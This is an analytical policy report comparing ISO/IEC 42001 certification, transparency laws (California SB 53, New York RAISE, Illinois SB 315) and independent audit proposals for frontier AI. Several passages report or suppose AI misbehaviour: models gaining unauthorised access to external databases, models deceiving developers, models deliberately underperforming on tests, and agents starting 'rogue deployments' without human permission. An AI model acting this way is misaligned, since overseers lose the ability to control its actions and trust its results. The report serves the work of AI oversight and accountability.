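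Accredited certifiers are easier to trace, and many gained accreditation only recently. Canada announced its first accredited certifier in September 2025. DQS (2026), a German certifier, gained accreditation from ANAB in February 2026, as did BSI in March, which was already accredited in Britain and the Netherlands. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announced accreditation by Italy's Accredia in July. Several of the largest AI vendors hold certificates, but not all advertise one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy audits, including ISO/IEC 27001, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, though that alone does not establish whether OpenAI is certified.

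Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works in much the same way as certification to the security standard. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the same two stages and three-year certificate, and a certifier may combine the audits for the two standards. Companies that already hold the security certificate can therefore add the AI one with less effort. But the people at risk from an AI system are often not the company's customers. A business that loses its customers' data is likely to lose customers too, so it has a commercial reason to run its security system well. The CV-ranking vendor has less of a commercial reason to manage its AI well, because its customers are employers, who may never notice that the software has wrongly rejected a good applicant.

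### Can a certified company ship a harmful system?

A vendor can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 while its software selects men and women at different rates. Suppose the CV-ranking vendor decides to tolerate a gap of up to 15 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. It tests every release, files the results and investigates any gap above its limit. The 10-point gap in its software is within the limit. An auditor could object that the risk assessment is inadequate, but could not cite a figure in ISO/IEC 42001 that the vendor had exceeded. NABCB's text also notes that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit", so the certificate would not settle whether the gap was lawful.

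Certifiers acknowledge these limits. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for quality management, which Google publishes, disclaims any assurance about the certified organisation's performance because the assessment relied on samples. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also rely on samples.

Supporters reply that a one-time product test has a worse problem, because it covers none of the changes that come later. BSI sells such a test alongside its certificates. In *EN 18286*, a webinar from July 2026, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), who work for BSI, describe a service that takes a company's model and dataset, measures properties such as fairness and robustness, and reports the results. Several of the measures come from ISO/IEC documents. Their slides present the service as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. (They also claim that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will need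 a third-party assessment, which is wrong under Article 43.)

A fairness test of the CV-ranking software could reveal the gap that the certificate doesn't show. If the vendor retrained the model a month later, the test result would be out of date, but the certificate would still be valid and the vendor would still have to manage the risk. The supporters are therefore right about one-time tests, but the certificate still isn't evidence that the software is fair. A buyer worried about discrimination would learn more from a recent test of the version on sale.

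A company could combine management system certification with product testing by requiring a test for every release and having its certifier check a sample of the results each year. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this arrangement but does not prescribe the tests or the pass mark. ISO says certifiers can also build the ISO/IEC 42006 rules into wider schemes for certifying AI products.

### Why the certificate does not satisfy Article 17

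Naderi and colleagues found large gaps between the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires and what ISO/IEC 42001 certifies, though the two sound similar. The letters in the table refer to points in Article 17(1).

| Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing equivalent | The whole strategy |
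| (b), (d) Design control, verification and validation | Requirements for the company's processes, plus optional controls | Evidence for each AI system |
| (f) Procedures for managing data | Controls in Annex A.7 | An obligation, as the company selects its controls |
| (h) Monitoring after sale under Article 72 | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each product in use |
| (i) Reporting of serious incidents under Article 73 | Nothing equivalent | A procedure for reporting to regulators |
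| (j) Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing equivalent | The whole procedure |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. In a few days, a company could write a procedure for reporting incidents to regulators and add it to its existing management system. The difference in scope is harder to resolve, because a company chooses what its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, whereas Article 17 applies to every high-risk system it provides. EN 18286, the European standard written for Article 17, therefore requires evidence for each system.

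A certified company would still have a head start. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with EN 18286 as high for documentation (clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001), management responsibility (clause 5), planning (clause 6), support such as staff and resources (clause 7), and evaluation and improvement (clauses 9 and 10). This is their assessment, and BSI sells services for both standards, but the overlap is plausible because both standards require named managers, controlled records and internal audits. The CV-ranking vendor could keep these, but before December 2027 it would have to add design, test and data records for the software, a plan for monitoring it after sale, and a procedure for telling regulators if the software causes serious harm.

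## The case for public transparency reports

A certifier would have few agreed criteria for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because experts still disagree about how likely the worst harms are and how to measure them. People who put disclosure first want developers to publish now how they manage these risks. Governments can then write stricter rules once they have seen the results.

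*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this case at length. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing and yearly audits. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and others check it. California enacted part of this approach in September 2025 as SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law and advises California on how to implement it.

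### Why start with disclosure?

A developer tests its model before anyone else can use it, and can see how people use it after release. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Much of this information already exists in internal documents, so publishing it should take little effort.

Lawmakers face what both reports call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules without fixing their content. A 2024 law that prescribed one test for dangerous biological knowledge might be useless by now, while a duty to publish the results of whatever tests the developer currently runs would stay useful for longer.

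Disclosure has already informed one law. Between February and May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published system or model cards reporting that their models had reached, or were approaching, levels at which the companies' own policies called for more caution. Bommasani and colleagues used these cards as evidence that the risks had grown since the veto, and the legislature cited their report when it passed SB 53. But the companies had published the cards voluntarily, so this doesn't prove that disclosure has to be compulsory. The legislature made it compulsory because, according to the findings that open AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

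Bommasani and colleagues also looked at industries that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. If regulators had seen this research, they could have acted sooner.

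That is plausible, but companies willing to deceive the public might also have published misleading reports. Bommasani and colleagues accept this. They call transparency "necessary but insufficient" and also want independent checks. They say they do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies.

Support for starting with disclosure extends beyond people who want heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Some supporters have joined the companies concerned. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser on the Carnegie report has joined OpenAI. Their arguments don't depend on who employs them, but the companies have reason to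 prefer disclosure to stricter rules.

### What three US states require

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All three enacted laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Its sponsors raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

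The laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. The CV-ranking vendor would have no duties under these laws, however unfair its software, unless it also trained a frontier model.

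Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must first publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

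Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model. The report must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires summaries, a company may leave out the test questions and the raw results.

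A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt too, although from January 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about them each year. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to death or injury. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer would have to report such a break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm, involved a loss of control that injured someone, or involved the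 model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. They want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The table is based on the texts of the three laws and on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of them by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
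|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
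| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the three, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

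Smaller differences in wording could matter as much as the deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. In New York, a developer needs the new office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. In the version that passed its first chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required companies to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which would make it easier to compare developers' claims.

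### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Leading developers had frameworks before any law required them, and Brookings, another Washington think tank, observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. But the law now requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above a threshold. If the developer releases a model without running the test, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. If it also claims in its transparency report that it ran the test, it commits a second violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the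 framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest error in scoring the test would probably not be a violation.

Employees may be the only people who know that the test never happened. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. (Davis Wright Tremaine presents the anonymous channel as something Illinois added, but California's act already contains it.)

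The promise is enforceable, but the company writes it. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply however high it sets its threshold. A developer can also change its threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so a model could be on sale before the public learns that its developer had relaxed the rule. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, a cautious company also has a reason to write vaguely. New York's requirement for detail partly addresses this problem.

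The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company liable for it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's legislature originally approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to bring the law closer to California's. In both states, the penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under these acts for neglecting their duties.

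Supporters rely more on publicity than on fines. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", because customers, journalists and competitors would notice a developer whose safeguards fell behind. That requires someone to verify developers' claims. SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to test a model or inspect the records behind a report, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The attorney general would have to learn of a problem some other way.

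California is already considering requirements beyond disclosure. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. The state began planning these stricter rules before the first yearly incident report under its disclosure law, SB 53, was due in January 2027.

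### Europe's reports to the regulator

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But Bommasani and colleagues explain that other required disclosures, including those on risk mitigation, go to the EU, national governments and companies that build on the model rather than to the public. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

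The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They must publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Alan Chan of GovAI notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that signatories also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave.

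With this arrangement, the AI Office can read details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. But everyone else has to trust the AI Office to spot problems. Bommasani and colleagues prefer publication in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from technology, and governments have few people to look for it.

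Third-party certification and transparency reports suit different kinds of evidence. Someone who finds a new way around a safeguard should tell the developer and the regulator first, but the developer could say publicly whether it tested the safeguard at all.

Another set of reports is entirely voluntary. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. The common questions make it easier to compare the companies that choose to take part. SB 53's ban on false statements also applies outside the documents that the law requires, so a frontier developer that misled readers about catastrophic risk in its OECD answers might be breaking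 California law.

### One system card, statement by statement

OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Comparing the card with the law shows what a similar card would have to contain today.

Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Providing such help would cross the company's "high" risk threshold, which OpenAI expected its models to cross soon.

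| Statement | Would SB 53 require it now? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests put the models close to helping novices | Yes, as a summary of results | Partly, with other tests of the released model |
| The models had not yet crossed the "high" threshold | Yes, as the outcome of the assessment | No, this rests mainly on OpenAI's word |
| Later models would cross it soon | No | Only by waiting, and by trusting OpenAI's later assessments |

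Outsiders had some evidence about the first statement. In a separate test, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of its strong biological knowledge. But a model that answers questions better than an expert may not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, so the test could not settle whether the model was below the threshold. OpenAI had defined that threshold, chosen its own tests and judged the results.

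A card published today would also have to list facts that anyone can check by using the model or reading its terms, such as its supported languages and restrictions on use. These are the easiest statements to verify but the least useful for judging catastrophic risk. The law would also require OpenAI to state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Readers could ask a named evaluator to confirm this, but Bommasani and colleagues would want to know, among other things, how long the evaluator had access, who paid it, and whether its contract limited what it could publish.

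Transparency reports are more useful when they also include forecasts. In February 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons. In May, it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Readers could check that the second card was consistent with the forecast in the first, but not whether Anthropic had judged the danger correctly either time.

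Outside researchers can test released models, but companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluations. Without that protection, a researcher who finds that a system card is wrong may be banned from the model.

### What companies may withhold

Supporters of transparency concede that trade secrets and security justify withholding some information. All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks, for instance, could help someone make such a weapon.

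Bommasani and colleagues suggest ways to limit the secrecy. Companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and they can give more sensitive commercial information to a government that keeps it secure. They can describe general risks openly, but should warn the people able to fix a specific vulnerability before publishing it. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that the industry is now so secretive that it could disclose much more with little harm to security or competition. This is convincing for basic facts about whether and how a company tests its models, but less so for the details an expert would need to repeat a dangerous test, where openness and security conflict most.

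The US Constitution sets another limit, because a duty to publish can count as compelled speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a law that requires factual statements than one that requires highly subjective ones. A state therefore takes less legal risk by requiring a developer to report its test results than by requiring it to declare its model safe or unsafe, even though many readers want that declaration.

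Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the redaction first. If a company hid an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, the public would probably find out only through a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

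## The case for compulsory independent audits

If a developer redacts its published safety documents, an outsider who has read the full versions can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) base their case for audits on this point in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They accept that companies have good reasons to keep much of their safety evidence secret, so they want independent experts to examine it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books.

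When audits are voluntary, a careful company that spends money and staff time on one is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, and the rival's models may be more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation for this reason, and they hope government buyers and insurers will create the demand. None of their eight recommended next steps is a general legal duty to be audited. Illinois created such a duty in July 2026.

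### Why publishing is not enough

Supporters of transparency reports accept that some safety evidence is too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential evidence to become more important as models improve. Developers may keep their riskiest models for internal use, where no outsider can test them. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, and someone who sees only its answers would struggle to notice.

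A company's own staff can see all the evidence, but they are poorly placed to judge it. People who work closely together tend to talk themselves out of doubts. The company is also racing competitors to release the model, so managers may press safety teams to narrow their tests or approve it early. Outsiders find problems that insiders miss. Government institutes in Britain and the US, for example, found safety issues when they tested models before release, and the developers then fixed them. Those developers had volunteered, however, so the tests show that outside scrutiny is useful but don't establish that the law has to compel it.

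Many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. The US, for example, began to require approval of medicines before sale after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues see the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify their own work. Compulsory audits can also fail, as they did at Enron and Wirecard.

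Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines a management system, and an EU notified body examines a product and the quality system behind it. A frontier auditor would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and decision-making together to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest.

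For example, an auditor might correctly find that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's own engineers use a version without that safeguard. The developer might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Two systems that are safe separately might be dangerous when an AI agent combines them. Or the public product might be secure while the model weights are not, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards.

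The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The state laws on frontier AI cover less, and California's and New York's leave out the last group.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit that lasts three weeks cannot support as much confidence as one that lasts three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. A high level does not mean the company did well, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026. The dates for the three higher levels assumed that companies and funders would invest in auditing methods.

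| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
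| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and premises at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and largely relies on the company's own statements for everything else. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to get past the safeguards and reads the documents the company provides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor might notice that the company has no documents for a safeguard promised in its policy, but probably would not notice that staff ignore the policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge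 that this would not be called an audit in some other fields.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares its policies with what staff did, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not trying to deceive anyone, so a secret training run could escape notice.

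At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also compares the company's computing records with its declared training runs, so a large undeclared run should show up as unexplained computing use. The audit would uncover most concealment, and a favourable finding would lapse when something important changed. Someone who expected the company to exploit every gap would still hesitate to rely on the result when the stakes were very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment.

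AAL-4 borrows from arms control and assumes the company may be cheating. Several unconnected teams verify the findings separately. They make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the US and China. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion.

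The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is a weak objection to either. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the state laws count as a large frontier developer. A stronger objection is that neither level can detect determined deception, which is what people who distrust AI companies fear most. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain work if developers followed the advice.

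### Who assesses frontier developers now

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or by checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge. They can strengthen the evidence with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the developer lacks.

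In the Forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and give them only the information necessary. The results mainly inform the developer's own decisions. The auditors Brundage and colleagues propose would choose the tests and criteria, and report to people outside the company as well.

Practice at the end of 2025 was closer to the Forum's model. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They worked under confidential contracts, usually tested a model only once, and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Some system cards did not name them. Among the first audits to reach AAL-1 was a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. (Three of the paper's authors work there.)

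METR has since gained more access. For the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR also saw the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

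No participant could veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own confidential information and leave the pilot without public notice. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This reliance on companies' cooperation may be the best argument for compulsory audits, since a company with a legal duty to undergo an audit cannot quietly withdraw, and the auditor does not need its goodwill to get access.

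In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company brought in six METR employees and gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question employees. More developers may adopt such arrangements, since the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

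METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a developer can limit what an evaluator publishes under this kind of access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

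People also disagree about whom to trust with such access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Access can also depend on the company's money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that one such investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing.

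### What Illinois requires

Advocates also wanted compulsory audits in California's and New York's laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither law kept the provision. New York dropped its audit clause before the RAISE Act was final, so the state will have developers' own documents but no independent auditor's opinion of them. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents Illinois's act as the next step, from transparency to verification.

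The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the statute is narrower, because the duties to report critical safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers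 are in other sections. An auditor would have to check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but not whether it reported every incident to the state.

The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by working with a few such experts. The act also restricts financial ties between auditor and developer, but it does not create a state body to approve auditors.

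The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test of biological weapons capability might have to argue for access. The same legal duty could therefore lead to a review of documents at one company and something close to AAL-2 at another.

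The lead auditor signs a report that must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must also disclose the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

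Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even when these officials ask for the report, the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The act requires the developer to justify its redactions, but it doesn't expressly let the auditor tell the public how much the redactions matter, which METR could do at Anthropic.

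A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks its own framework. An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own, but it could give the attorney general grounds to sue over the failures it describes. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules, including independent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with those instead.

A favourable report would show that a developer complied with Section 10, not that its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A new model scores 58%, the developer releases it without the safeguards, and the auditor confirms the score. The developer has kept its promise, but if a model that scores 50% could already help someone make a weapon, the public is still in danger. The act sets no lower threshold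 for the auditor to apply, and it has auditors recommend better ways to comply, not safer thresholds.

The audit could still make people safer by exposing broken promises. If the developer had never run the test, an auditor who asked for the records would probably find out, whereas under California's law the public might depend on a whistleblower to learn this. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028 to find such problems early.

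### California's verifiers and Virginia's bill

California has made rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom approved two laws on the subject in September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

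An auditor that wants to become an IVO will submit its qualifications and the tests, measures and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the auditor can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and remains free from control by the companies it assesses. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

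The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, inadequate records and cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider any other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, starting at least a year after its designation.

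*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. But the act expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. A developer might choose to do so to win customers, or because a court could take the audit into account. If few developers volunteer, California could have a well-designed system for approving verifiers but few audits.

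The second law covers a wider group. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking the CV-ranking vendor's controls against California's employment rules would probably have to register, even though the vendor is not a frontier AI developer.

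To register, an auditor must describe its services, list its certifications and explain which standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Registration is therefore weaker evidence of competence than designation as an IVO, for which the agency must judge the applicant's expertise.

Registered auditors must tell their clients what they examined, what they found and how to correct any deficiencies. They must also disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would help a reader see when a clean result came from a shallow audit. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor after giving it written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about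 accountants in good standing.

Virginia's HB 797 is part of the same state debate. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms, checking both safety protocols and legal compliance. The comparison fits Illinois best, because audits are also compulsory for companies listed on a stock exchange.

### What the EU's platform audits have produced

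The EU already requires some of the largest technology companies to have their online platforms audited, though not their frontier AI. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with duties such as handling complaints about removed posts, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and reducing risks to elections or public health.

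The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion about any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information.

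The first reports came out in November 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consulting firm FTI audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist company. Many of the overall opinions were negative, but a platform could get a negative opinion for failing just one of dozens of duties. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, because regulators and researchers can use them to decide where to look.

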